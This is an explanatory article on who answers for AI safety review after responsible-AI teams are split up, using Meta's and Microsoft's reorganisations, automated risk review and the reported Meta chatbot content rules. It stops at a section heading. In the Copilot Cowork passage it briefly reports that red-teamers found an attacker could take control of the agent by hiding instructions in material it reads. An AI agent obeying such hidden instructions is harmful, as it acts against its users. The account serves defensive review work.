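# Who answers for AI safety review when a responsible-AI team is split up

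## What a responsible-AI team does and what changes when it is split up

A responsible-AI team's main job is to find and reduce the harms that its company's AI products may cause. Its members carry out safety review, which means examining a model or product for possible harm before the company trains it further, uses it internally or releases it. These teams go by many names, including "AI ethics" and "AI governance". Several large developers have closed such teams, or stopped running them as separate units, and moved their members into product, research or infrastructure groups.

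Splitting up a responsible-AI team differs from laying it off, because the reviewers keep their jobs and often work on the same problems. When Meta split up its Responsible AI team in 2023, a spokesperson said the move would "bring the staff closer to the development of core products and technologies", according to ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well*. What the company loses is not obvious, and depends on what the team did and how much of that work its members can take to their new teams.

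### Six jobs

Teams differ, and few do everything in this table.

| Job | What it involves | After a dispersal |
|---|---|---|
| Write the standard | Deciding which harms to look for, which tests a product must pass and how much risk is tolerable | Individuals can still draft, but someone must keep a single version |
| Review products | Testing, reading design documents, questioning engineers | Moves with the reviewer |
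| Approve or block | Giving or withholding permission to go ahead | Lapses unless the company reassigns it |
| Keep the decision record | Writing down what the company decided, who decided it, on what evidence and over which objections | Old files survive; new entries need a keeper |
| Compare risks across products | Noticing that separate products share a fault, or that small risks add up | Needs a body that sees all the products |
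| Answer to outsiders | Explaining decisions to regulators, researchers, journalists and users | Needs a standing contact who can speak for the whole company |

Review is the part of the team's work that best survives a split, because the skill belongs to individual people. Someone who knows how to test a chatbot for dangerous medical advice can still do it after the team is split up. But she may have less time for it, because she now reports to managers who have a launch date to meet and who set her work, pay and promotion.

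Sign-off is the recorded approval that a product or model needs before it can go ahead. Unlike a skill, the authority to give it comes from the company, so when the person who holds it moves to another group, the company has to decide again whether she keeps it. The same is true of stop authority, the power to halt a release or a training run without the consent of those who want it to proceed. If nobody reassigns these powers, the manager who wants the release may end up making the decisions, or neither of two groups may take responsibility for them. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how the second problem happens when two teams each wrongly assume that the other is already taking care of a risk.

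The record of past decisions survives a reorganisation, but it is useful only if someone makes people write down their objections, including those that were overruled. Otherwise, a product group can propose a feature that reviewers rejected two years earlier, and nobody in the room will know why they rejected it.

Comparison across products suffers most, because each embedded reviewer sees only one product. Auditors see the same problem in other industries. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), a briefing for company boards from the Institute of Internal Auditors, warns that risks to a whole enterprise become harder to detect when information about them stays in separate units. It also cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals, in which only 9% reported a mature effort to combine that information. So a company that disperses its reviewers and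 trusts them to combine their findings on their own is relying on something most organisations have not managed.

### Doing the work, answering for it, and liability

Responsibility for a safety review can mean doing the review, accepting the risk or being legally liable. Suppose a reviewer reports that a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice. A product director reads the report, judges the risk tolerable and releases the chatbot. A user is harmed and sues. The reviewer did the review, but the director is the risk owner, the named person who accepts a risk for the company and answers for that choice. The company is liable if the court finds for the user.

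In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2014) distinguishes responsibility from accountability. In his usage, responsibility means contributing to an outcome, and accountability means having to answer for it or face sanctions. He argues that accountability should follow responsibility, because sanctions against people who could not reasonably think themselves responsible give nobody a reason to behave better. Liability is narrower than either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that writers often conflate liability with responsibility, and that focusing only on who must pay compensation leaves out much that is useful in the wider idea.

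The person who answers for a harm need not have caused it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) builds on the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify itself to the forum, which can ask questions, pass judgement and possibly impose sanctions. The forum may be a regulator, an oversight committee or, in some settings, a journalist. Anyone setting up this relation must decide who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. A company may designate an officer as the accountable actor because of her place in the hierarchy or her ability to explain what happened, even though she wrote no code and ran no tests.

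When the team is split up, the review work continues somewhere, and liability mostly stays where it was, since a reorganisation inside one company does not usually change whom an injured user can sue. The duty to answer is more easily lost. Before the split, a board member who wanted to know why the chatbot was released could at least ask the head of the responsible-AI team what her team had found and whom it had told. Afterwards, there may be eight reviewers under eight managers, each able to explain only one component.

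### The problem of many hands

When many officials contribute in many ways to a policy, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. Thompson (1980) named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, and he thought that the usual responses to it distort the idea of responsibility.

One response is to make the person at the top answer for everything below. Thompson argues in a 2014 article that a leader who ritually "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, and that the search for whoever made the mistake often ends there. Another response is to blame the organisation as a whole, which leaves all its members equally guilty or equally excused, whatever each of them did. Thompson does not object to fining organisations, but he would also ask whether each individual's act or omission was a cause of the outcome, and whether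 she acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

Responsibility then depends largely on which excuses are accepted. Thompson (2017) examines these excuses in *Designing Responsibility*, including "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have". This is often true in a large organisation, because one employee can stand in for another. But everybody can say it, so accepting it from one person means accepting it from the next, until nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore relaxes the causal test. An act still counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had the other sufficient acts not occurred.

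An executive can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake she did not foresee if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, for example because staff had strong incentives to finish quickly. On this view, an executive who moves reviewers under managers with launch targets, without adding other safeguards, would find it hard to claim surprise when reviews get shorter.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in her 1996 essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, which lists many hands as one of four barriers to accountability. The others are treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and the software industry's practice of owning its products while disclaiming liability for them. She describes the problem of many hands at several levels. Companies develop software without any one person being responsible for all the decisions, separate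 groups of engineers write separate modules, programs depend on other programs, and hardware faults mix with faults in code. Cooper and colleagues, Nissenbaum among them, find the problem worse in machine learning. One group frames the task and picks the data, another chooses the model, another trains and compares versions, another monitors the product after release, and any of them may be building on a model that a different company trained. Splitting up a responsible-AI team affects the company level by removing a group that had some view of all these stages.

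Braham and van Hees (2009) dispute that the difficulty is one of principle. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, they argue that philosophers have been too quick to conclude that joint action leaves a shortfall in individual responsibility, mainly because of a fault in their method. Despite the phrase "many hands", Thompson thinks investigators can pursue individual responsibility much further than they usually do, provided they describe the outcome narrowly. For example, they may be unable to say who caused the environmental damage of an oil spill but still be able to say who skipped the usual precautions in drilling the well. For an AI company, the problem is therefore partly one of paperwork, because investigators can find out who saw a test result and who decided it was acceptable only if somebody recorded it.

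Even so, the harm can exceed the sum of everyone's identifiable faults. Thompson would therefore name particular overseers in advance to answer for monitoring the organisation's structure and changing it when it fails. He concedes the irony of adding more people, though their responsibilities would be more precisely defined. Closing a review team is also a decision about structure, usually made by a few identifiable executives, who can answer for it even if they never worked on the product that later went wrong.

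### The three lines model

Banks and many other companies try to prevent such gaps with the three lines model. The first line is the people who make and sell the product, and they manage its risks day to day. The second line provides expertise on those risks, and monitors and challenges how the first line handles them. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board independently of management. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) maintains the best-known version. It set out the model in a position paper (IIA, 2020), then replaced the paper with a new statement on 8 July 2026 (IIA, *Statements of Position*). The core structure did not change, according to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026).

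A responsible-AI team looks like part of the second line, and splitting it up moves its members into the first. That alone does not breach the model, because the IIA's 2020 paper allows first- and second-line roles to be "blended or separated", provided that managing risk remains part of first-line work. An embedded reviewer can therefore still hold a second-line role, but she has a conflict of interest if the manager who reviews her performance wants to ship the product she is supposed to challenge.

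The model's popularity is also weak evidence that it works. In a 2015 survey that Schuett cites, 75% of internal auditors said their organisation followed it, but he found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. In 2022, he found no sign that the big technology companies or the AI laboratories had adopted it. He also cites critics who say it can create a false sense of security, because dividing responsibility among several people leaves no one really in charge.

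### Embedded or separate

The first argument for embedding reviewers in product teams is timing. A reviewer who sits with the engineers hears about a design in the week someone sketches it, when changing it takes an afternoon. A central reviewer may first see it as a finished product with an announcement date. ITPro's article criticises Meta's decision but acknowledges that staff placed within product teams could bring other perspectives into development while the product can still be changed. The embedded reviewer also knows the product. Schuett lists as known weaknesses that second-line functions often lack the skill to challenge the first line and may not realise they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Engineers with a separate ethics department can also come to regard harm as that department's responsibility.

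Supporters of a separate team reply that early knowledge is of little use to someone whose position makes it too risky to act on it. They want independent challenge, which is criticism of a risk decision by someone who does not report, directly or indirectly, to the people making it. Experience in finance gives them some support. In one critique that Schuett summarises, second-line functions were too close to the profit-seekers and drifted towards their attitude to risk, while the risk-takers had incentives to put profit first. A separate team also retains knowledge beyond the life of any one product and can compare products. Under the 2026 version of the three lines model, as Mims summarises it, second-line functions should remain separate enough within the organisation to identify patterns and emerging risks.

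Thompson explains that an overseer needs both independence and knowledge, but "knowing more may require depending more". The most important knowledge, about tendencies that have not yet caused trouble, comes largely from years inside the organisation and from friendly colleagues who pass things on.

A company also doesn't have to choose strictly between a separate central team and reviewers placed in product teams. A central team still belongs to management, and the IIA's earlier paper said that second-line roles are never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting lines. A company could place reviewers among the engineers but have them report to a central office, so the product team need not set their pay. Corporate privacy work offers a rough precedent. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research that recommended both a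 dedicated privacy professional working across the company's internal boundaries and more expertise inside the business units.

There are no good outcome studies, but whether embedding safety reviewers in product teams works probably depends on the hazard. It works well for faults that are specific to one product and easy to fix early, but poorly for risks that span several products and for cases where the right decision is to delay the launch.

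### Teams that only advised

Many responsible-AI teams had less authority to lose than their names suggested. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) found in *Minimum Viable Ethics* that AI ethics staff lacked authority over products and depended on leadership's support. When Rakova and colleagues took early results from their interviews to a workshop, the first recommendation to come out of it was to create an ability to veto, which suggests that practitioners didn't already have one. Press reports cited by ITPro described Meta's team as having "little autonomy" well before it was split up. Schuett observes that ethics, policy and technical safety teams rarely consider themselves responsible for risk management.

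If a responsible-AI team could only advise, splitting it up doesn't remove any authority to stop projects, so outside critics can easily overstate the loss. The company may even present itself more honestly afterwards, since outsiders no longer mistake an advisory group for one with that authority.

Advice from a standing team carries more weight than advice from a single colleague. If the head of the team objects in writing and a director goes ahead anyway, a later investigator can find a record that the director overruled the objection. An embedded reviewer with the same concern may raise it in a meeting and then let it drop. If her old team lead used to escalate her concerns to someone with the power to settle them, she has lost that route too.

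### How four acceptable risks exceed a limit

Safety review can fail even when every reviewer is competent and every manager is honest. In an invented example, a company builds a voice assistant that can move money between a customer's accounts. Separate teams build its speech recognition, language model, identity check and payment tool, and each team has its own embedded reviewer. Company policy caps a product's chance of serious failure in its first year at 5%. Each team estimates a 2% chance for its own part, compares that with the 5% cap, and accepts the risk.

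If the failures are independent, the chance that a given part works is 0.98, and the chance that all four do is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.922. The chance of at least one serious failure is therefore

1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.078, or 7.8%.

The product is well over the limit. Four people accepted 2% and nobody accepted 7.8%.

The estimate assumes that the four parts fail independently. The total is only 2% if they always fail together, for example because they share a faulty data centre, and 8% if no two ever do. So whether the product breaks company policy depends on how often the parts fail together, which no team can learn by studying its own part. The estimate also leaves out failures caused by how the parts interact. The speech system may transcribe "fifteen" as "fifty" within its normal error rate, and the payment tool may then transfer fifty exactly as instructed. Neither team would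 count that as a serious failure of its own component.

The excuse that Thompson discusses also applies in this example. If one team had cut its risk to zero, the other three would still carry 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%, and the product would still be over the limit. Each of the four can therefore truthfully say that its own restraint would not have brought the company within policy. But all four meet Thompson's relaxed test. If any one team is left out, each of the remaining three becomes necessary to the breach, because two teams together carry only about 4%.

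Giving each of the four teams an allowance of 1.25% would have kept the product within 5%, however their failures were related, because four times 1.25% is 5%. The joins between their work would have needed a separate allowance. Somebody has to set these figures before the teams start work, and a reviewer inside one team can't set them for the other three.

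## Meta: from a responsible-AI team to automated risk review

In 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, closed a team that looked for harms in its products, and in 2023 it split up another. Safety review continued, and by 2025 the company was extending its privacy review programme to cover AI and child safety, while planning to automate most of the work. A US government order sets out who must answer for privacy review, and comparing Meta's handling of other harms with this makes it easier to judge.

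### Two teams in fourteen months

Margaret Stewart, a vice president at what was then Facebook, set up the Responsible Innovation team in 2018 to help product groups find possible harms to society while they were still building. The team had about two dozen members, including engineers and ethics specialists, and consulted outside privacy specialists, academics and users. Meta closed it in September 2022. Taylor (2022), in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*, attributes the closure to cost-cutting. The company had just reported its first fall in revenue since going public, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said teams would shrink. Meta said it remained committed to the team's aims and that most members would move to other roles, but it did not guarantee everyone a job.

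The Responsible AI team lasted another fourteen months, until November 2023, when Meta moved most of its members into its generative AI group and others into AI infrastructure. The team had already been through several shake-ups, according to The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure*. Jon Carvill, a Meta spokesman, said that the members who joined the generative AI group would keep supporting responsible-AI work across the company, and that the change would let Meta "better scale to meet our future needs". An article in the trade publication Computing described the move as sensible and similar to the software industry's practice of moving security checks to the start of a project.

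Meta had begun releasing generative AI tools to advertisers only the month before, so most of the team moved to the area where new products were coming fastest. They now worked for the group that wanted to release those products.

Carvill's assurance covered what people would work on but not who would approve anything. Neither The Decoder nor Computing names a group that took over the team's reviews, or a person who could refuse a release on grounds the team might have raised. Carvill also did not explain how much time the members would have for company-wide work, or who would decide when it conflicted with a product deadline. Press reports that the team had little autonomy suggest it may have had no approval power to pass on. If so, either someone else at Meta already held that power or nobody did, and Meta has not said publicly which.

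### Privacy review, where somebody has to sign

Privacy review at Meta has a firmer basis. In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused Facebook of violating a 2012 privacy order. The company agreed to pay $5 billion and reorganise how it handles privacy, without admitting or denying most of the allegations. A federal court approved the deal in April 2020 (Cohen, *Facebook's $5B Settlement With the FTC Is Now Official*).

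Facebook's *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* (2020) welcomed the agreement for making privacy "everyone's responsibility". Taken alone, that would be a recipe for the problem of many hands. The order is more specific. These are the main duties in the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019):

| Duty | How it works |
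|---|---|
| Named officers | The company designates compliance officers, including its chief privacy officer for product. It can remove them only with a majority vote of the board's privacy committee |
| Review before launch | Staff assess the privacy risks of every new or modified product and record the outcome, for example approval, approval on conditions or rejection |
| Written report on material risks | For products aimed at minors, or using health or financial data, among others, staff must also list known safeguards that the company did not adopt, with reasons |
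| Certification | The chief executive and the compliance officers certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies, and every year that the company meets the whole order |
| Outside assessor | An independent professional assesses the programme every two years for twenty years, and may not rely primarily on management's word |
| Board committee | Independent directors meet at least quarterly, and see the assessor without management present |

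A false certification would expose Zuckerberg and the compliance officers to civil and criminal penalties, according to a statement by the commission's majority (FTC (2019)). But the order lets Zuckerberg rely on his personal knowledge, summaries of the reviews and incidents, and "sub-certifications" from knowledgeable staff, so he does not have to inspect anything himself. His certification is therefore only as reliable as the reports he receives. Because each sub-certification has an author, though, an investigator could trace a particular part of the certification to the person who vouched for it.

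The order requires a review and a recorded decision, but it does not give the compliance officers a veto and lets the company decide how to resolve disputes. Meta's *Privacy Progress Update* describes a process in which privacy specialists from several departments decide what a product team must change before launch. Disputes go to the heads of product and policy, and finally to Zuckerberg. The final authority to stop a launch therefore rests with someone who has strong commercial reasons to release the product. For privacy, at least, he decides knowing that he will have to certify the programme.

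Meta has also placed privacy teams inside its product groups, but it kept a central office, an internal audit function and a single system for recording decisions. By Meta's count, more than 3,000 people work mainly on privacy and review an average of 1,400 products, features and data practices a month. This privacy staff is over a hundred times the size of the Responsible Innovation team. Meta had the money and a legal reason to keep both central and embedded reviewers for privacy.

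But the order protects only information about users. If Meta builds a chatbot for teenagers, it must examine what the chatbot does with their messages, but the order does not require anyone to examine its replies.

### A questionnaire and an instant decision

In May 2025 the US broadcaster NPR reported on internal Meta documents describing a plan to automate up to 90% of the company's risk assessments. *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI* (Burleigh, 2025) reports that until then people had carried out nearly all of Meta's privacy and integrity reviews, and they needed sign-off from others before an update could go out.

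Under the plan, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project. The system then returns an "instant decision" listing the risks it found and the measures the team must take before launch. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, confirmed this much in an interview with the International Association of Privacy Professionals, reported in IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*. The process would start with privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security, and he expected it to spread to accessibility and copyright. A person reviews the case if the system flags a problem or encounters something its rules don't cover. According to The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection*, products in the European Union would stay under a separate process.

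Meta disputed NPR's account. Sherman complained of "unfortunate mischaracterizations" and denied that AI was making risk decisions at Meta. He said that people write the rules ahead of time and the system applies them. For example, a new product could pass through a set of data-deletion rules before a final human review. The company told Burleigh that it would automate "low-risk decisions" and keep people for new or complex ones. But documents NPR obtained reportedly listed AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods among the subjects for automation. EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight* added that people could review high-risk cases manually, though not by default, and that privacy teams might no longer have a say in delaying launches.

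Both accounts could be true. Many changes that touch on child safety are trivial, such as a new colour for the "report" button, and a company could automate the review of those while sending the serious ones to experts. Whether this works depends on how well the system tells them apart, starting from what the product team has written.

Suppose a team builds a feature that suggests new contacts to users of all ages. On the questionnaire, the team truthfully answers that the feature isn't aimed at minors. An experienced reviewer would probably then ask whether the feature could suggest a thirteen-year-old to an adult stranger. A questionnaire will include that question only if its writers thought of it.

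Even a small error rate would matter at Meta's scale. If the company automated 90% of its 1,400 monthly privacy reviews, the system would handle 1,260 of them. If it wrongly passed a hypothetical 1% of those, about 13 projects a month, or roughly 150 a year, would miss the human review they needed. Human reviewers make mistakes too, so it would be more useful to compare the system's error rate with theirs.

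Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation from 2020 to 2022, accepted that the old process could be more efficient but warned that if the company pushed automation too far, "the quality of review and the outcomes are going to suffer". In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, makes a broader objection. It argues that a reviewer needs expertise in several disciplines and has to understand things a technical description does not reveal: who will use a product, in what setting and with what effect on others.

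Automation could also fix some of the problems caused by splitting up the team, because a shared system applies the same standard to everything and can keep all the results in one place. A rule that is too lax would affect every team until someone noticed, but Meta could then correct it for all of them at once.

It is harder to say who accepts the risk when the system lets a project through. In a manual review, someone looked at the product and agreed that it could go ahead. With Sherman's pre-written rules, whoever writes a rule accepts a class of risks without seeing the products that will fall into it. The product team vouches for the facts, and a third group presumably decided what counts as low risk. This could work well if that person answered for the rule and a named product manager answered for the questionnaire. Neither Sherman's account nor Meta's statement to Burleigh assigns those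 roles.

### The cuts to risk staff

On 23 October 2025, Meta told employees in its risk organisation that it was eliminating some of their jobs. Michel Protti, the chief compliance and privacy officer for product, said technology could now handle routine processes (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*). Meta did not say how many jobs it was cutting. Radical Compliance, in *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, put the number at more than 100 and thought the affected teams were responsible for complying with the FTC settlement. GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce* reports that the cuts reached programme managers for product risk and a shared-services team, and that Meta folded another team into a renamed regulatory compliance group. CPO Magazine wrote that staff responsible for AI safety were also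 affected.

A hundred people would be a small share of the 3,000 who worked mainly on privacy, if they came from that group. The number alone is little evidence of whether review got worse. If the jobs consisted of chasing teams for missing forms, software may well do them better. But the defence of automated review depends on experts being available for difficult cases, so it matters a good deal whether Meta cut those experts or the people who chased forms, and the job titles don't show which.

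Protti moved into his product privacy role as part of the FTC settlement, according to Radical Compliance, and the order requires the holder of that post to certify the privacy programme. Protti, who announced the cuts, is therefore one of the people who would answer personally for a false statement about the programme's condition. That gives him a reason to be careful about which privacy jobs he removes. The order also requires Meta to re-evaluate the programme after any material change to its operations, and the outside assessor must look for gaps. None of these checks covers reviewers whose work lies outside privacy.

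### The chatbot rules that four groups approved

Before those cuts, on 14 August 2025, Reuters' *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (2025) described an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's assistant and the chatbots on its platforms. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it.

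The rules permitted a chatbot to hold romantic or sensual conversations with a child. It could also praise a child's attractiveness, with an example about an eight-year-old, but could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the Reuters report, also says that a chatbot could argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and could write a false story about a living person's health if it added that the story was untrue. According to the document, its standards described acceptable behaviour, which was not necessarily ideal.

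Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and, after Reuters sent questions, removed the passages that allowed flirtation and romantic role-play with children. Its spokesman Andy Stone said such conversations should never have been allowed, and called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He also acknowledged that the company had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had pointed out, and it declined to provide the new version. *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots*, from Senator Edward Markey's office, took the timing of the removal as evidence that the company had no regard for child safety. Meta later restricted its chatbots' conversations with teenagers about self-harm and romance, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens*.

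Four approvals do not establish who owned the document. The published account does not say what each approver was asked to judge, or whether any of them could have blocked the document alone. A lawyer may have approved the rules because they broke no law she knew of, and an engineer because the team could build what the rules described. A policy specialist might have checked them against Meta's public positions. The chief ethicist's job sounds as though it covered the remaining question of whether a chatbot should talk to children like this at all.

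Stone described an error without identifying who made it. If Meta's policies already prohibited sexualised content about children, then two sets of company rules contradicted each other, and the people training the chatbots had the permissive one. The approvers may have read the examples and accepted them, they may have approved 200 pages without reading every example, or somebody may have added the passages after the approvals. Each would be a different failure, with a different person responsible. A decision record for the passage itself would show which of these happened, which the list of departments on the front of the document cannot do.

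No source shows that splitting up the Responsible AI team in 2023 caused any of this. Reuters drew no such link and did not report when Meta's staff wrote the passages. The old team might have caught them, or it might have objected and been overruled. Its former members in the generative AI group might even have worked on the rules. Meta also still had a chief ethicist, who approved the rules, which counts against the idea that no ethics staff were left to ask.

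A privacy review would have left a better record of the decision. If the same chatbot had collected health information from teenagers, staff would have had to write a report before launch describing the risks, the safeguards Meta had rejected, and why. Zuckerberg would have received a summary that quarter, and the outside assessor would have received the full report. Meta might still have made a bad decision, but an investigator would have known where to start.

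The episode also weakens one of Meta's arguments for automated review. Sherman's reassurance was that people write the rules and the system only applies them. But people also wrote the Content Risk Standards, and a system that applied them correctly would have permitted the conversations. If review consists of applying written rules, the authority to write and change those rules becomes the most important kind of sign-off, and someone needs to be responsible for it even more than for any individual launch.

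### Risk Review in 2026

By March 2026 Meta was presenting automation as an achievement. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026) announced that the company was turning Privacy Review into a wider Risk Review "with AI at its core", covering privacy, safety and security. The system fills in documents, finds applicable legal requirements, scans proposals and code for problems while engineers are still writing, and monitors products after release. Protti wrote that Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, and that experts used to spend hours on standard forms before a review could begin.

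He said that in most cases AI does a first pass and experts check it for accuracy, while concentrating on the newest and most serious problems. This sounds like more human involvement than NPR's documents suggested, yet he also wanted manual work to be the fallback, not the default. Both statements could be true if experts check only a sample of the results, but he did not say whether they do. He claimed "dramatically better outcomes" but gave no figures for missed risks or for how often an expert overrules the system. Without those figures, an outsider can't tell whether the new process is better or only faster.

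Meta kept cutting staff. In the spring it announced about 8,000 layoffs, just over a tenth of its workforce, though Straus News' *Meta Axes Over 1,000 Workers Across 3 Manhattan Offices* gives no separate figure for risk reviewers. In August the company reportedly dropped a restructuring plan that would have laid off thousands, because the AI it depended on was not good enough (Shanklin 2026, *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*). The plan was not specifically about risk review, but dropping it suggests that Meta had become more cautious about what AI could replace. It would be useful to know whether anyone had also checked that the AI used in risk review was good enough.

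Meanwhile, people outside Meta were setting some of its product rules. On 26 August Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by a coalition of state attorneys general that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to keep young people hooked. It also accepted restrictions, including a two-hour daily limit for teenage users. Separately, a New Mexico judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion for lying to the public about its data privacy practices, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*.

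The FTC order remains the exception because it threatens individuals, but Meta has disputed who may enforce it. One of its lawyers told a federal judge in Washington that his court, not the commission, has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. The executives' certifications go to the commission, so their value depends partly on how readily it can act if one is false.

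In June 2026 Meta also hired the founders of Virtue AI, a start-up that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, reportedly with members of their team. Four months later it was letting them go. Stone blamed "clashing work styles" and said that Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's main AI division, remained focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Parts Ways With Virtue AI Hires*. As in 2023, Meta said that a large product-building group would carry on the work, and did not name anyone in that group who would answer for it.

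## Microsoft: an ethics team closed, a central office kept

When Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team in March 2023, it kept the Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules for AI products. The closed team had helped designers apply those rules. Questions about who should have approved a Microsoft product can therefore go to that office or the chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton. Meta, by contrast, named no group to take over the reviews of the team it split up. But an office that writes the rules can still lack the staff to help designers apply them, or the authority to delay a product.

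### The team that explained the rules

The Ethics and Society team was largest in 2020, with about 30 members, including engineers, designers and philosophers. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* quotes a former member recalling that colleagues would read the central office's principles and say, "I don't know how this applies". The team showed them how to apply the principles and wrote rules where none existed. It also designed a role-playing game, Judgment Call, which helped designers imagine the harms a product might cause and discuss them during development.

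In October 2022 Microsoft cut its ethics team to about seven people and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, explained the decision in a meeting whose audio Platformer obtained. He said that Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. Microsoft had a commercial reason to hurry. It later told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year.

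One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, citing the harm the company had already done to society. He declined because the pressures had not changed. He also assured staff that the team was "evolving" and would not disappear. More of the work would happen inside product teams, he said, and the central hub was "devolving its abilities and responsibilities". He was unusually open that responsibility was moving, but he did not name anyone who would take it on.

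The remaining members found they were too few to carry out their plans. On 6 March 2023, Montgomery told them on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team after all, as part of 10,000 layoffs across the company.

Microsoft replied that over six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI, both in product teams and in the central office. Platformer counted three groups at the company still working on the risks of AI. But Microsoft also said that its responsible-AI staff, "along with all of us at Microsoft", were accountable for putting its principles into practice. This has the same weakness as Facebook's promise to make privacy everyone's responsibility. The increase in staff also does not address a complaint from a member of the closed team that nobody was now looking at the design of AI products as a whole.

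The team had limited power even before the cuts. In 2022 it wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E system to make pictures from written prompts. Testers had found that an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, were enough to produce images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own. The team suggested blocking living artists' names and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's work to anyone who searched for the name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in several test countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool to address the memo's concerns.

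Microsoft may have responded to the concern without accepting the proposed remedies, but neither account identifies who rejected them. The team still existed when it wrote the memo, so its later closure cannot explain the outcome. Someone outside the team decided what to do about the problem it had identified.

### How a product gets through review

The central office's main rulebook is the Responsible AI Standard, which dates from 2019. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams recently helped to rewrite it, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). It now has core requirements for every AI product and further ones for particular cases, such as agents that act on a user's behalf. A new generative AI product goes through roughly these steps:

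1. An employee answers a few factual questions about the product. Software uses the answers to set a risk level and list the requirements that apply, much as Meta's questionnaire does.
2. The product goes to the central office's Sensitive Uses programme if its use or misuse could seriously injure someone, restrict human rights, or affect a person's legal status or life opportunities.
3. The product team tests for the risks it has identified and adds safeguards. For new and high-impact technology, a central group called the AI Red Team also attacks the system to find its weaknesses.
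4. Assessment teams examine the results before release. Microsoft often releases the product to a small group first.

Copilot Cowork went through a Sensitive Uses review because it can take actions such as sending emails and managing calendars. The reviewers and the AI Red Team identified the main risks, including that an attacker could take control of the agent by hiding instructions in material it reads. The product team ran its own tests and made the agent ask for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. Microsoft released it through an early programme in March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

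This division of labour is sensible, because people outside the product team helped decide what to look for, while its members knew how to test and fix the product. But Microsoft's account of the case does not identify who judged the remaining risk acceptable.

It is also hard to establish who can refuse a deployment. The firmest limit is the Standard's ban on certain "restricted" uses, which applies when Microsoft wants to deploy another company's AI application. For sensitive uses, the review can require the team to take further steps to manage the risk, but this is a weaker power than a veto. The team must also write down the remaining risk and its reasons for going ahead. This record is useful, though the people who write it are the ones who want to proceed.

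Microsoft reports more than 1,900 submissions to the Sensitive Uses team since 2019, including over 450 in the year to June 2026, and nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews in that year. These figures count cases and don't show how many releases the office stopped, if any.

Disagreements can move up through several layers. "Champions" inside the product groups help colleagues apply the Standard and work with division-level leaders, who support corporate vice presidents from every part of the business. Those vice presidents sit on the Responsible AI Council, which Scott leads jointly with Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. In a statement for the UK AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) said it convenes its leaders to make "tough calls". The council holds quarterly oversight meetings, so a dispute about next week's launch would presumably need a special one. A committee of the board of directors also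 follows the programme's progress.

Scott's position is awkward because, by Montgomery's account, he was one of the two executives pressing for speed in 2022, and a reviewer's objection that a launch is moving too fast may end up with him. Engineers might ignore a council without the chief technology officer, which is a reason to include him, and he shares its leadership with Smith. But neither man is independent of the company's commercial aims. Lower in the company, the champions have a similar problem if the groups they advise set their pay.

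### Who turns rules into designs now

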